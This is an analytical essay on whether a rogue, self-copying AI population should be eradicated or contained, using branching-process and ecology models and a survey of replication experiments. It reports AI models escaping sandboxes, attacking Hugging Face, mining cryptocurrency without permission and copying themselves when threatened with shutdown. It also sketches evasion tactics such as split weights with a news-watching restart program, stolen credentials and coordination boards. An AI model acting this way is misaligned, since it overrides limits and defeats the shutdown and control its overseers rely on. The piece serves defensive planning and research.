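# Eradicating or containing a rogue AI population when one surviving copy could rebuild it

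## What is the argument for eradicating a rogue AI instead of containing it?

A rogue AI is an AI system that keeps itself running without any human's authorisation. If it also copies itself from computer to computer, the copies together make up a rogue AI population. Nobody knows of a lasting one. Researchers who plan for the possibility disagree about whether to aim for eradication or containment. Eradication means bringing the number of active copies to zero everywhere, so that the search can end. Containment means holding the population, or the harm it does, below a chosen level for as long as the threat lasts, and accepting that a few copies will survive. Much of the disagreement arises because the program can copy itself, so one surviving copy may be able to become a million again.

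In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post in the newsletter The Real AI, David Krueger recounts a scenario exercise he took part in with well-known AI thinkers and current or former government figures in Washington, D.C. Krueger is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and founded the nonprofit Evitable. The plot came from AI 2027, a fictional forecast of how an AI company might lose control of its systems. The AI openly went rogue, so the players didn't have to argue over whether there was a problem, and they shut it down internationally, going as far as unplugging the servers. The lockdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that they had lost. They expected the surviving AI to outmanoeuvre everyone else and rebuild its power by hacking, by manipulating people or by some route nobody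 in the room had thought of. They had also switched off the AIs that might have been able to compete with it.

This is weak evidence. The game ended with the players forecasting their defeat, and the forecast depended heavily on the assumption that the survivor was a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. The account also comes from a single participant, who argues for restraint in building such systems. But the sequence of events is easier to believe than the ending. A shutdown that reaches nearly every machine but takes months gives a few copies time to hide. If it also covers the AIs that defenders would have used, the surviving copies face less opposition than before.

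### What counts as a copy

Model weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how an AI model responds. A stored copy is a file of weights on a disk, which does nothing by itself. A running copy is one that a computer has loaded into memory and is using to produce output. To act in the world, a running copy also needs a harness, which is ordinary software that gives the model its instructions, passes its output to tools such as a web browser, and then calls the model again, over and over.

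Stored copies matter because they can survive measures that stop every running copy. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes a hypothetical rogue AI that splits its weights across many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the news suggests that governments are relaxing their emergency measures, the program restarts the AI. This would require access to a great many devices, but the AI would run again, though possibly very slowly.

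In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal hacking test escaped a sandbox meant to isolate them from the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Krueger responded in *…but have the weights left the server* that OpenAI should have to demonstrate that no copy was still running on someone else's computer, while conceding that such a copy did not seem very likely. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, several people objected that developers normally keep weights on separate, better-guarded machines, and one said there was no sign that those machines had been breached. Another commenter thought the question too narrow, because a harness that escaped with stolen login credentials could keep calling the model on OpenAI's own servers. A rogue agent might then persist even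 though its weights had never moved, and investigators searching for weight files elsewhere would miss it.

Krueger replied to the doubters that the burden of proof lies with the company. This applies the eradication standard to one escape, so the company has to show that no copies are at large, and showing that there are probably none is not enough.

### Degrees of success

Public health officials needed words for degrees of success against self-copying things long before software engineers did. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* describes a scheme discussed at the Dahlem Workshop, a specialist meeting, in March 1997. The last column of the table applies the scheme to AI.

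| Level | Meaning for an infectious disease | Dahlem example | Counterpart for a rogue AI population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Disease at a locally acceptable level; measures continue | Diarrhoeal diseases | Copies or damage below a chosen level; policing continues |
| Elimination of disease | No cases in a defined area; measures continue | Neonatal tetanus | No harm in one country, though copies may still run there |
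| Elimination of infections | No infections in a defined area; measures against their return continue | Measles, poliomyelitis | No running copies in one country or network; defences against re-entry stay up |
| Eradication | Permanent worldwide zero; measures can stop | Smallpox | No running copies anywhere; searches and restrictions can stop |
| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | None | No stored copy left on any disk, backup or public site |

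Containment corresponds to the first row. Gruetzemacher uses the word more narrowly, for an emergency step that cuts a rogue AI off from data centres, networks and power, and calls the later removal of the threat "threat neutralization".

The scheme fits AI less well at the bottom of the table. Smallpox counts as eradicated although laboratories still hold the virus, which is tolerable because a frozen virus can't escape on its own. A stored AI with a restart program attached might start running again on its own, and someone could restart a copy of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. Having no running copies would then not be enough to meet the other half of the definition of eradication, that control measures can stop, and a campaign against software might have to aim for something close to extinction.

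Epidemiologists have not settled on a term for removing a disease from one region. A year after the Dahlem workshop, a conference group proposed replacing "elimination" with "regional eradication", a phrase that Dahlem participants had thought contradictory, in a text published by the CDC, the US public health agency. Clearing a region is valuable against measles, which travels with people whom officials can vaccinate, but less so against a rogue AI, because a copy is a file that can cross a border over any network connection.

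### When containment is enough

People have good reasons to settle for controlling diarrhoeal disease and most other nuisances rather than eradicating them. Containment is sound when the harm is limited, a smaller population does proportionately less harm, and the threat does not gain an advantage over time.

Whether containment is enough depends largely on whether the harm is proportional to the number of copies. Suppose 10,000 rogue copies each steal $100 a day, a million dollars in all. Removing 99% of them cuts the loss to $10,000 a day. Hunting down the last hundred could easily cost more than they steal, so a sensible government would stop there and keep a police unit on the case. Suppose instead that any one copy could design a devastating weapon if left undisturbed for a few years. Removing 99% would still leave a hundred copies able to do it, so the campaign might slow the work without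 preventing it.

The most famous case for containment depended on the condition about time. In 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan argued that the United States should meet Soviet pressure with "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment" (excerpted in CFR's *Primary Sources from the Cold War*). Kennan (1947), in *Sources of Soviet Conduct*, granted that the Kremlin was patient too. It had no timetable, and it would retreat before superior force and try elsewhere. But Kennan expected time to favor the United States. Russia was still by far the weaker party, with an exhausted population and a lopsided economy. The Soviet state had transferred supreme power only once, and the new leader had taken twelve years to consolidate it, at the cost of millions of lives. Kennan asked what ten to fifteen years of successful containment would mean for such a country, and expected the strain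 to end in either the break-up or the mellowing of Soviet power.

The Soviet Union became more dangerous for a time, most obviously after it tested a nuclear weapon in 1949, but it still collapsed in 1991. Containment can evidently survive an adversary that gains strength for a while, though it depended on the Soviet Union's underlying weaknesses. A stored copy of an AI does not tire or face a succession crisis, and as computers get cheaper the same weights become easier to run. But a copy that sits still falls behind as the defenders' systems improve. The hardest question in the dispute is which of these effects would be stronger.

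### The argument in premises

Put together from Krueger, Gruetzemacher and the discussion around them, the argument for eradication has four premises.

1. A rogue AI population can keep growing, with no clear limit short of the computers it can reach.
2. A few survivors, perhaps only one, can rebuild the population after a campaign has removed the rest.
3. Survivors become more capable over time, and do so faster than the defences against them.
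4. The loss if the population eventually overwhelms its opponents is far larger than the cost of acting against it.

The conclusion is that people should aim for zero surviving copies rather than accept a tolerable number. Some of the premises support it more than others.

Growth by itself supports acting early. If a population doubled every five days, a month's delay would leave 64 times as many copies to find. The five-day figure is invented, but Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, expect a doubling time of days for small models spreading across cheap household devices, which they think may be only months away. Fast growth does not make it necessary to remove every copy, however, because repeated removals could keep the population down even if it kept growing back.

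Because a rogue AI population can recover, authorities can't safely stop partway through suppressing it. Gruetzemacher argues that if they lift emergency measures before neutralising the threat, the situation returns to where it stood before. Yet recovery is as good a reason for permanent suppression as for eradication. Measles returns where vaccination lapses, so health services keep vaccinating. Gruetzemacher describes an equivalent for AI, in which power is restored but networks and consumer devices stay disconnected indefinitely, and also considers replacing the infrastructure outright. Both measures would be almost certain to work but extremely costly, and Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would choose them unless the damage had already approached an existential scale. The first two premises together therefore show only that the choice is between eradication and permanent suppression.

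The third premise leads people to reject indefinite suppression, because a defence that works this year may not work in ten years. It also has the least support. For it to hold, survivors would have to improve relative to their opponents while hiding and using far less computing power than a leading laboratory. One commenter on Krueger's post about OpenAI expected something like the age of computer viruses that began in the 1980s, in which rogue AIs would persist and do damage but could not take over, because they could not improve themselves faster than the AIs in the laboratories. Krueger replied that they might still lead to a takeover by making it impossible to pause AI development.

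That reply has force even if containment can work while the defenders keep building more powerful systems, because having to keep building them is itself a drawback of containment. Krueger raises the same worry about the Washington exercise, asking whether humanity would have to go on racing indefinitely in case a rogue AI was hiding somewhere. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful. In Krueger's summary, Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" is that if people can build AIs that reliably share their aims, those AIs can compete for control as effectively as rogue ones, and the outcome depends largely on numbers. Krueger distrusts this, partly because it seems to assume that the friendly AIs need not worry about their own creations going rogue.

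Fiction about escaped AIs divides in the same way. *What if Agent-4 breaks out* compares several such stories. In one, the AI compromises a billion devices, trains itself into something much stronger and wipes out humanity within a month. In another, shortages of data and computing power slow everything down, and the rogue AIs are one nuisance among many. These stories aren't evidence of what would really happen, but their endings differ mainly because their writers made different assumptions about how fast an AI can improve.

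The fourth premise justifies large sacrifices for a small reduction in risk, but permanent containment, stronger defences and eradication would all qualify if they lowered the chance of disaster enough. The size of a possible loss is also not enough on its own to decide what to do. Contributors to Scientific American reject the inference from "AI development could cause extinction" to "shut it all down" because people care a great deal about what they would give up. They are discussing AI development in general, and few people would miss a rogue AI. But a campaign to eradicate one might have to switch off networks and power stations that people value, so it could itself do enormous harm.

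If all four premises are true, a world with no survivors is much better than a world with a few. But a government can only choose what to attempt, and an attempt at eradication may fall short or do great damage. Dowdle lists three main indicators that a disease can be eradicated: an effective way to interrupt transmission, a practical test sensitive enough to find the infections that matter, and no refuge for the agent outside humans. For a rogue AI, these would be a way to stop it copying itself, a way to detect the copies, and no computers beyond the searchers' reach. The four premises don't establish any of these, so they don't show that eradication is possible. The second premise even implies that it is harder, because the more easily a lone survivor can rebuild the population, the more thorough the campaign has to be.

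Krueger wrote in a comment that people cannot stop a loose rogue AI from improving itself or taking over "unless we can track down or contain all the copies". This condition is less strict than the conclusion above, because it allows containment as long as every copy is covered.

There are objections to nearly every step of this argument. A lone survivor might die out before copying itself, and present systems may replicate too poorly or improve too slowly for the premises to hold. Campaigns to eradicate diseases, pests and computer worms have often left some behind. A nearly successful purge could leave the copies that are best at hiding, and the emergency measures might hurt people more than the AI would have. Even if a campaign did remove the last copy, it might be impossible to confirm this. The small chance that survivors would cause a catastrophe also has to be weighed against the chance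 that the campaign would cause one.

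## Can a population regrow from one survivor?

One surviving copy of a rogue AI can rebuild a whole population, but it may die out first. Searchers might soon find it, or the owner of its computer might wipe the disk. Its prospects depend mostly on how fast it copies itself compared with how fast people remove copies. This can be modeled as a branching process, which grew out of Francis Galton's nineteenth-century question about how often a surname disappears when each man has a random number of sons. *The Branching Process* (Xia, 2025) applies the model to new mutations, viruses and invading hornets.

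### The odds for a single line

In the simplest model, each running copy makes new copies at a rate b, and people remove it at a rate d. A line is a copy and all its descendants, and q is the probability that a line eventually dies out.

The next thing to happen to the copy is either removal, with probability d/(b + d), or copying, with probability b/(b + d). Removal ends the line at once. Copying leaves two copies, and the line then dies out only if both of theirs do, which has probability q². So

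q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b, and the smaller one is the probability that the line dies out. If b is greater than d, the line dies out with probability d/b and lasts with probability 1 − d/b. With n survivors, all n lines would have to die out, so at least one lasts with probability 1 − (d/b)ⁿ. If b is less than or equal to d, every line is certain to die out.

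*Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2020) gives the same formula for the chance that a few infected people start a major epidemic. Researchers used the formula during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 to estimate the chance of sustained transmission in Nigeria if the virus arrived there.

Suppose each rogue copy makes 0.2 new copies a day and defenders remove each copy at a rate of 0.1 a day. Both rates are invented, and laboratory tests of AI copying can't show how fast defenders would find copies in the wild. At these rates, one survivor has a 50% chance of founding a lasting population, and ten survivors have a 99.9% chance. The table varies the removal rate and keeps copying at 0.2 a day.

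| Removal rate per day | Chance that one survivor's line lasts | Chance that at least one of ten lasts | Average time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 90% | Over 99.9% | 38 days |
| 0.10 | 50% | 99.9% | 69 days |
| 0.18 | 10% | 65% | 345 days |
| 0.20 or more | 0% | 0% | No lasting growth |

Lines that die out usually do so early. Novozhilov, Karev and Koonin's *Biological applications of the theory of birth-and-death processes* gives a formula for the chance of extinction by any particular date. In the example with d = 0.1, a lone survivor's line has a 39% chance of dying out by day 10, a 49% chance by day 30, and a 50% chance of ever dying out. A line that survives 30 days has a better than 97% chance of never dying out, because by then it usually has many copies.

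Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, reach the same threshold through an engineering analysis of AI agents that could pay for their own computing and start new instances of themselves on other machines. They argue that persistence becomes practical when new instances start faster than existing ones are taken down (b > d). An agent that pays its way must also expect to earn at least as much as it spends on computing, tools, fees and failed attempts, or it will have no money to copy itself. Under the branching process, a small population that meets both conditions can still die out by chance.

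The formula for n survivors assumes that their lines of descent are independent, but those of software copies might not be. Qu and colleagues describe agents that all draw on one shared wallet, so whoever controls the wallet can stop the whole group. Ten such agents are closer to one survivor than to ten independent ones. Xia makes a similar point about bee colonies, where a thousand insects with a single queen have only one chance to avoid extinction.

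The averages also don't show how unevenly copies reproduce. In the example with d = 0.1, a copy makes two others on average before someone removes it. Suppose instead that one copy in a hundred made 200 others and the rest made none. The average would still be two, but a survivor picked at random would make no copies 99 times out of 100. So a population can grow quickly even if most of its members would not restart it on their own.

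A survivor's chance of rebuilding a population also depends on where it ends up. Xia reports that a queen of the Asian yellow-legged hornet leaves an average of 3.9 reproducing daughters in France, where it has one distantly related competitor, and 1.3 in South Korea, which already has several close relatives. Under a standard assumption about how the number of daughters varies between queens, a single queen's line would die out about 2% of the time in France and 58% of the time in South Korea. A rogue copy's chance of rebuilding could differ just as much between a neglected server and a closely watched network.

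### What a near-total purge buys

A population that loses 99.9% of its members can recover in about ten doublings, because the loss divides it by 1,000 and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. With b = 0.2 and d = 0.1, the population grows at a net rate of 0.1 a day, doubles about every seven days, and returns to its old size in about 69 days.

A more thorough purge gains little time, because each further tenfold reduction delays regrowth by only another 23 days. A campaign that cut a million copies to one, on average, would have removed 99.9999% of them and delayed regrowth by 138 days, and the one copy left would have a 50% chance of rebuilding the population. Only the step from one copy to zero gains more than a few weeks. The demand for complete eradication rests on this arithmetic, which is correct as long as the removal rate falls back to 0.1 when the purge ends.

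But suppose defenders kept up enough pressure after the purge to hold the removal rate at 0.3 a day. Then d would exceed b, and every line would eventually die out, however many there were. Aliee, Rock and Keeling (2020), in *Estimating the distribution of time to extinction of infectious diseases*, found that the average time to extinction in such a population is roughly proportional to 1/(d − b) and grows only with the logarithm of the starting number. By their method, a thousand survivors would last about 64 days on average. A million copies would last about 133 days, so the same pressure would eliminate the population even without the purge, but would take about 69 days longer.

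The time to extinction depends heavily on how far the removal rate exceeds the copying rate. If defenders removed copies at a rate of only 0.21 a day, the same thousand survivors would take well over a year to die out on average. *Evolution and the duration of a doomed population* shows that when the two rates are equal, extinction is still certain but the average wait is infinite. Defenders can also widen the margin by making copying harder, for instance by patching the software that the AI breaks into.

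The removal rate d has to exceed b everywhere copies are still running, not only on average. If defenders quickly find copies on cloud servers but never check old computers in people's homes, the population on the servers will die out, but a single copy on a home computer can keep multiplying. The copies that survive a purge may also be the hardest to find, in which case the removal rate measured before the purge is too optimistic. Defenders therefore don't need to remove every copy at once, but they have to keep up the pressure everywhere a copy could survive until the last lineage has died out.

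### Copies that wait

The branching process counts running copies. Novozhilov and colleagues note that in the usual model, a population that reaches zero stays there unless there is immigration. Stored copies can supply that immigration. They don't age, and if someone or something starts one, the running population goes from zero to one.

A stored copy can restart a population, much as a seed or a spore can. Killing every plant in a field does not clear the field if there are seeds in the soil. However, a seed contains the machinery to start growing once it is wet and warm, whereas a file of weights needs a computer, electricity, a harness and a trigger. The trigger might be a person who wants the AI back, a scheduled task, or a small monitoring program like the one in Gruetzemacher's scenario. A monitoring program has to be running to detect when to restart the AI, which at least gives searchers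 something active to look for.

A restarted copy has the same chance of regrowing a population as any other lone survivor. Suppose that someone or something, somewhere in the world, restarts a stored copy once a year on average, and that b and d are again 0.2 and 0.1. Half of the restarts fail, but the chance that at least one takes hold within five years is still about 92%. If defenders hold d above b, every restarted line dies out, but they have to keep it there as long as a stored copy and a possible trigger remain.

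A long wait might also hurt the AI's chances of regrowing. The passwords it stole may have expired and the security holes it used may have been closed, so a copy that spread easily when someone stored it could have b below d when it restarts. With an open-weight model, though, new owners could run the old weights with a new harness and new tools.

### When a few copies are too few

So far we have assumed that b is the same whether there is one copy or a million. If copies depend on one another, that assumption is wrong, and one survivor may be nearly harmless. Ecologists call a fall in a population's growth rate at low numbers an Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish in a group outlived a goldfish on its own. A strong Allee effect creates a critical population size, below which the population shrinks and above which it grows.

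The European spruce bark beetle probably can't start a population from the few individuals that arrive in a shipment. Liebhold and Tobin (2008), in *Population Ecology of Insect Invasions and Their Management*, report that US port inspectors intercepted it 286 times between 1985 and 2001. The beetle has never established itself in North America, though suitable trees are plentiful there. The likely reason is that it can colonise a living tree only when large numbers attack together and overwhelm the tree's defences.

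Liebhold and Tobin argue that it can be enough for an eradication campaign to push an insect population below the threshold and let the rest die out, and that people who call eradication impossible often assume a campaign must kill every insect. Foresters have cleared sparse populations of gypsy moth with one or two aerial sprayings that kill at most 95% of the insects. They can also raise the threshold by disrupting mating with artificial scents or releasing sterile males. Tobin, Berec and Liebhold (2011), in *Exploiting Allee effects for managing biological invasions*, recommend looking for more ways to strengthen existing Allee effects or create new ones.

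Most of these tactics exploit the difficulty of finding a mate, which is no obstacle to software or to insects that reproduce without mating. The beetle is a more useful comparison because a rogue AI might need many copies working together to break into a well-defended computer.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, turned this idea into a model in October. They had a recent case in mind: during the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used a message board to share what they had learned about security holes and to coordinate. The model counts active AI systems, N of them. In each interval of time τ, the population loses a fraction μ of its members to shutdowns, expired passwords and so on. The members also make one joint attempt to gain more computing resources, which succeeds with probability p(N). Success adds κ new members for each existing one. Average growth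 is therefore

τ × dN/dt = N × [κ p(N) − μ]

The population neither grows nor shrinks when p(N) = μ/κ. This condition sets a threshold population size only because p(N) rises with N. If the agents worked separately, each with the same chance of success, p would not depend on N, and the model would reduce to the earlier one with b = κp and d = μ.

To get a formula for p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They assume that searching a little deeper always solves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved, so the probability of failure falls exponentially with depth. But each extra level multiplies the number of paths to explore, and with it the work. Depth therefore grows only with the logarithm of the work, and the failure probability falls as a power of the work. If the agents divide the search efficiently, the work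 they do is proportional to their number. Starting from a tested group of N₀ agents with success probability p₀,

1 − p(N) = (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

Here β is the collaboration gain, which measures how much extra agents help. Setting p(N) equal to the break-even probability p* = μ/κ and solving for N gives the critical population size:

N* = N₀ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − p*)]^(1/β)

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the break-even success rate is 20% and β is 0.035. With β this small, doubling the number of agents removes only about 2.4% of the remaining failures. The ratio in the brackets is 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035, about 28.6, gives 28.9, and multiplying that by 16 gives a break-even population of about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 of these agents would therefore see the population shrink, even though a population of 500 would grow.

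To purge 10,000 such agents, defenders would have to remove about 96% of them, not all, because the remainder would on average dwindle. One survivor would be far below the threshold.

#### How much weight the threshold can bear

Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy model and do not claim that present systems have a threshold or are near one. The threshold of 463 is very sensitive to β. They fitted β to OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069, each from three data points. Those two extremes give thresholds of about 1,800 and about 90. The test also didn't involve adding members to a population, which is what p(N) is supposed to describe.

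The result depends on how well large groups cooperate. If work grows more slowly than the population, the threshold in the same example rises to about 1,714 in one variant. If it levels off, the threshold is about 550, but with a slightly smaller collaboration gain no population can grow. If agents get in each other's way in large groups, the population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 members. The model also assumes that there are always more computers to take over.

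For a lone survivor, the most important assumption is that the population loses a constant fraction of its copies in each interval, whatever its size. Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting losses rise with numbers, since a large population is easier to detect. A small population would then lose a smaller fraction, so break-even would fall when few copies remain. A hidden copy might also make up for its lack of accomplices with patience. Beetles have to attack a tree together to overwhelm it, but a program that nobody is looking for can spend a year searching for one weakness. This seems the best reply to the Allee argument, but it depends on the copy staying hidden.

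The threshold also falls as the individual agents improve. If 16 agents succeeded 15% of the time instead of 10%, the threshold would drop from 463 to about 90. At 20%, the group of 16 would break even. Once one agent working alone does better than break-even, a single survivor is enough to regrow the population. An estimate made for one model may therefore be useless for its successor, and Crawley and Tanaka want laboratories to repeat the measurement for each new generation of models.

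Defenders can try to raise the threshold, much as foresters do. In the same example, raising the fraction lost per interval by a quarter lifts the threshold from 463 to about 2,900. Halving the collaboration gain, perhaps by cutting the channels through which copies share discoveries, lifts it to about 13,400. These figures are no more reliable than the numbers used to calculate them, but they suggest that interfering with cooperation could help as much as finding more copies. It is unclear whether this would work. Even among animals, researchers have quantified few Allee effects in nature, as Anderson, Gillingham and colleagues (2025) note in *Can a Mate‐Finding Allee Effect Be Elicited to Help Eradicate Invasive Mammals?*. They used a simulation of stoats to explore whether people could create one deliberately.

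Luck can also carry a population past the threshold, because the threshold describes average growth. For a lone survivor, this is very unlikely if copies are added one at a time. If copying runs at only 80% of the removal rate until there are 20 copies, one survivor would reach 20 about 0.3% of the time, and for a threshold in the hundreds the chance is practically zero. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, however, a joint success adds many members at once. If μ is 0.2 and κ is 1, which fits their break-even of 20%, a group of 400 has nearly a one-in-five chance of jumping to 720 in the next interval. A campaign that relied on the threshold would need to reduce the population well below it.

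### When one survivor is enough

A single survivor can be expected to found a lasting population, with a probability that isn't negligible, only if several things are true together.

1. The survivor is running, or something will restart it.
2. Working alone, it makes copies faster than defenders remove them. In the first model this means b > d for a population of one, and in Crawley and Tanaka's it means κ p(1) > μ.
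3. Its copies can make further copies in the same way, and there are enough computers within reach for them to do so.
4. Copying stays ahead of removal until there are too many lines for bad luck to end them all, which in the example with d = 0.1 takes only about ten.
5. Defenders do not later push the removal rate above the copying rate everywhere, or find one shared account or weakness that stops every copy at once.

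If copies are made at a constant rate b and removed at a lower constant rate d, independently of each other, the probability that a population regrows from one survivor is 1 − d/b. When the copying rate is twice the removal rate, that probability is one half. If an attempt fails but a stored copy survives, that copy can start another.

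## How far do today's AI systems fit the argument?

In laboratory tests, AI systems can now install working AI models on other computers, and at least one fairly small model has copied itself that way. None of these tests seems to have included defenders who hunted down the copies while the AI was making them. Researchers have begun to measure the branching process's copying rate b under easy conditions, but know very little about its removal rate d. They know even less about whether a rogue population could grow large, or whether survivors would improve faster than their opponents.

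### Copying in the laboratory

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering four abilities an AI would need to replicate on its own: obtaining money and computing power, getting its weights out of its developer's systems, setting itself up on new machines, and staying on them for a long time. The five leading models they tested did not pose a credible threat of replicating on their own, though they managed many of the steps. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models of that period were good at dealing with companies that rent out computers but poor at copying themselves onto the machines and keeping their access.

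In May 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research reported tests on computers with planted security flaws. An agent had to break into one, transfer the files that a model needs, and start the model there, so that the new copy could go on to the next computer. Within 12 months, the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's best models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

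Overall success can rise this steeply because copying is a chain of steps, and one failure ruins the attempt. If the job had ten equally hard steps, a rise from 6% to 81% overall would mean a rise from about 75% to 98% on each step. Models that already do most of the steps fairly well can therefore be closer to doing the whole job than their overall scores suggest.

The 81% is the rate at which Claude, Anthropic's model, installed a copy of Qwen, not of itself. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their weights, so Palisade asked their models to install Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the news site The Slop explains. The more relevant figure is the 33% success rate of Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, which had to install a copy of itself. At that rate, a copy that made one attempt a day would produce a new copy every three days on average, and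 its line could last only if defenders took longer than that, on average, to remove each copy.

A loose copy would probably succeed much less often than Palisade's agents did, because many of the machines it tried would be patched or too weak to run it. Live in the Future points out that a competent administrator would have patched the flaws in Palisade's target machines, and that all the targets had graphics chips able to run a model. Palisade also told the agents to replicate, and the harness carried out their commands without human review.

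In June 2026, researchers in Toronto described an AI worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. Zhou and Freeman cite the work as showing that an AI agent can break into other machines on a cluster of graphics chips and copy model weights onto them. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, gives results for each stage of an attack by a worm of this kind. It found security flaws about 80% of the time, exploited them about 53% of the time, and then replicated 88% of the time using some ready-made tools. If the three rates can be multiplied, about 37% of full attempts succeed. The worm was least successful at exploiting flaws, which is also the stage defenders can do most to prevent, by patching.

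Graphics chips are expensive, and their owners tend to notice when someone else is using them. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic looked at whether an AI could spread across much cheaper devices. In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get another small model running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. Getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine often frustrates human programmers, and ordinary malware usually fails on a system its author didn't plan for.

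In another experiment, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had too little memory to hold the model alone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Together they produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. The researchers split the model themselves, according to a detailed account by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). The experiment therefore shows that a model can run on such boxes, but not that it could copy itself onto them without help.

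The experiment closest to the argument used an isolated network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. Zhou and Freeman put a worm on one machine, and it had to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), and seven in the fifth, according to 量子位. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but not yet complete the process reliably, according to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

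But the worm installed a smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on each imitation device, because the devices were too small to run GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 directed the copying from a separate server, so switching off that server would have stopped the spread even if Llama was still running on all eight devices. Zhou and Freeman also let the worm into the devices without a login, and they call the result an upper bound on success in the real world. They warn that small models may be months away from replicating if they keep improving at their historical rate. At that rate, they roughly estimate that a small model should match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

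Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments had not shown self-replication. Anthropic's own testing software launched the AI programs, the researchers told them to spread, and the target machines needed no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," Kurtzer wrote in a post that Nolan quotes. The Dispute Index reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and took the post as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

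Kurtzer is right that the AI did not reproduce itself on the network of eight machines, because it installed a weaker model while running somewhere else, and the weaker model could not have carried on alone. The complaint that researchers told the AI to spread matters less for the case for eradication, which starts from a population that is already copying itself, perhaps because a person set it going. Palisade's Qwen result is harder to dismiss because the model did install itself, though it too had easy targets.

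There is some evidence that an AI might start copying itself without being told to. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models realistic jobs, such as balancing the load on a computer service, and in some scenarios threatened them with termination. More than half of the models scored above the researchers' safety limit for uncontrolled replication. The agents could create copies as part of the job, so the tests measured inclination more than ability to escape. In a simulation mentioned in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, an older version of ChatGPT tried to copy itself to another drive when told that it was being shut down.

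In these experiments, nobody seems to have noticed strange traffic, patched the flaw after the first break-in, or wiped the infected machines one by one, as real defenders would. A better test would give one team a self-copying AI and another team control of the network, tell the second team to remove every copy, and count how often one survived. The equipment for such a test already exists, and we would learn more about recovery from even a crude version than from another rise in the copying score.

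### Breaking out and staying out

An AI can break out of a test environment without escaping for good. Futurism reports Anthropic's claim that a preview version of Claude Mythos got out of a sandbox during testing, accessed the internet and sent a message. Live Science mentions an experimental agent, built by researchers linked to Alibaba, that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. The OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face was more serious because it targeted another company's systems.

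RepliBench's four abilities help show how far each incident went. The cryptocurrency miner obtained a resource. OpenAI's models reached systems outside the laboratory and exploited them, which is a large part of what a worm has to do. But none of the three is known to have got its weights out, set itself up on a machine its developer did not control, and stayed there. If the weights stayed where they were, the developer could end the whole episode by stopping the run in one place that it owned, as long as it noticed in time.

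The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence that a model can break out of a real company's containment, but weak evidence that a rogue population could recover from a purge. It also suggests that a model can get into a company's systems outside the laboratory, which was the most doubtful stage of the laboratory experiments. Critics can reasonably say that planted flaws and missing passwords made those tests too easy, but Hugging Face's systems were not deliberately left open for a test. The remaining doubts are whether the model could then find hardware big enough to hold it and keep that hardware for weeks while an alarmed company is looking for it.

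Attackers can also leave useful things behind without leaving a copy. Stolen passwords keep working until someone changes them, and a later agent could read notes that an earlier one left on a message board. Passwords and notes can't run, so they don't count as survivors here, but they could still raise b for the next AI that gets out.

### Weights that nobody can recall

An open-weight model doesn't need to escape, because its developer has already published its weights. The developer can take down the original page but can't delete the copies on other people's disks, and those people can upload them again under another name. If they compress the model or train it further, a search for exact copies of the original will miss it.

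Zhou and Freeman note that an AI worm might not carry its weights, since it could download them again from a public hub. The part that has to survive a purge could then be very small, perhaps only a harness and some instructions, which would leave defenders less to look for on each machine. But the worm would depend on the hub, whose operators could block the download or record who requested it. If the worm lost access, it would need another source of weights.

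The idea of a last surviving copy is less clear when a model's weights are public. Suppose a campaign found and wiped every machine in a rogue population built on GLM-5.2. Many uninvolved people would still have the weights, and any of them could write a new harness and start another population. It would lack the old one's notes, passwords and money but have the same underlying abilities. Whether to call this a recovery or a new outbreak is mostly a matter of terminology. In the branching process, it is immigration, at a rate that depends on how many people both want to start such a population and know how.

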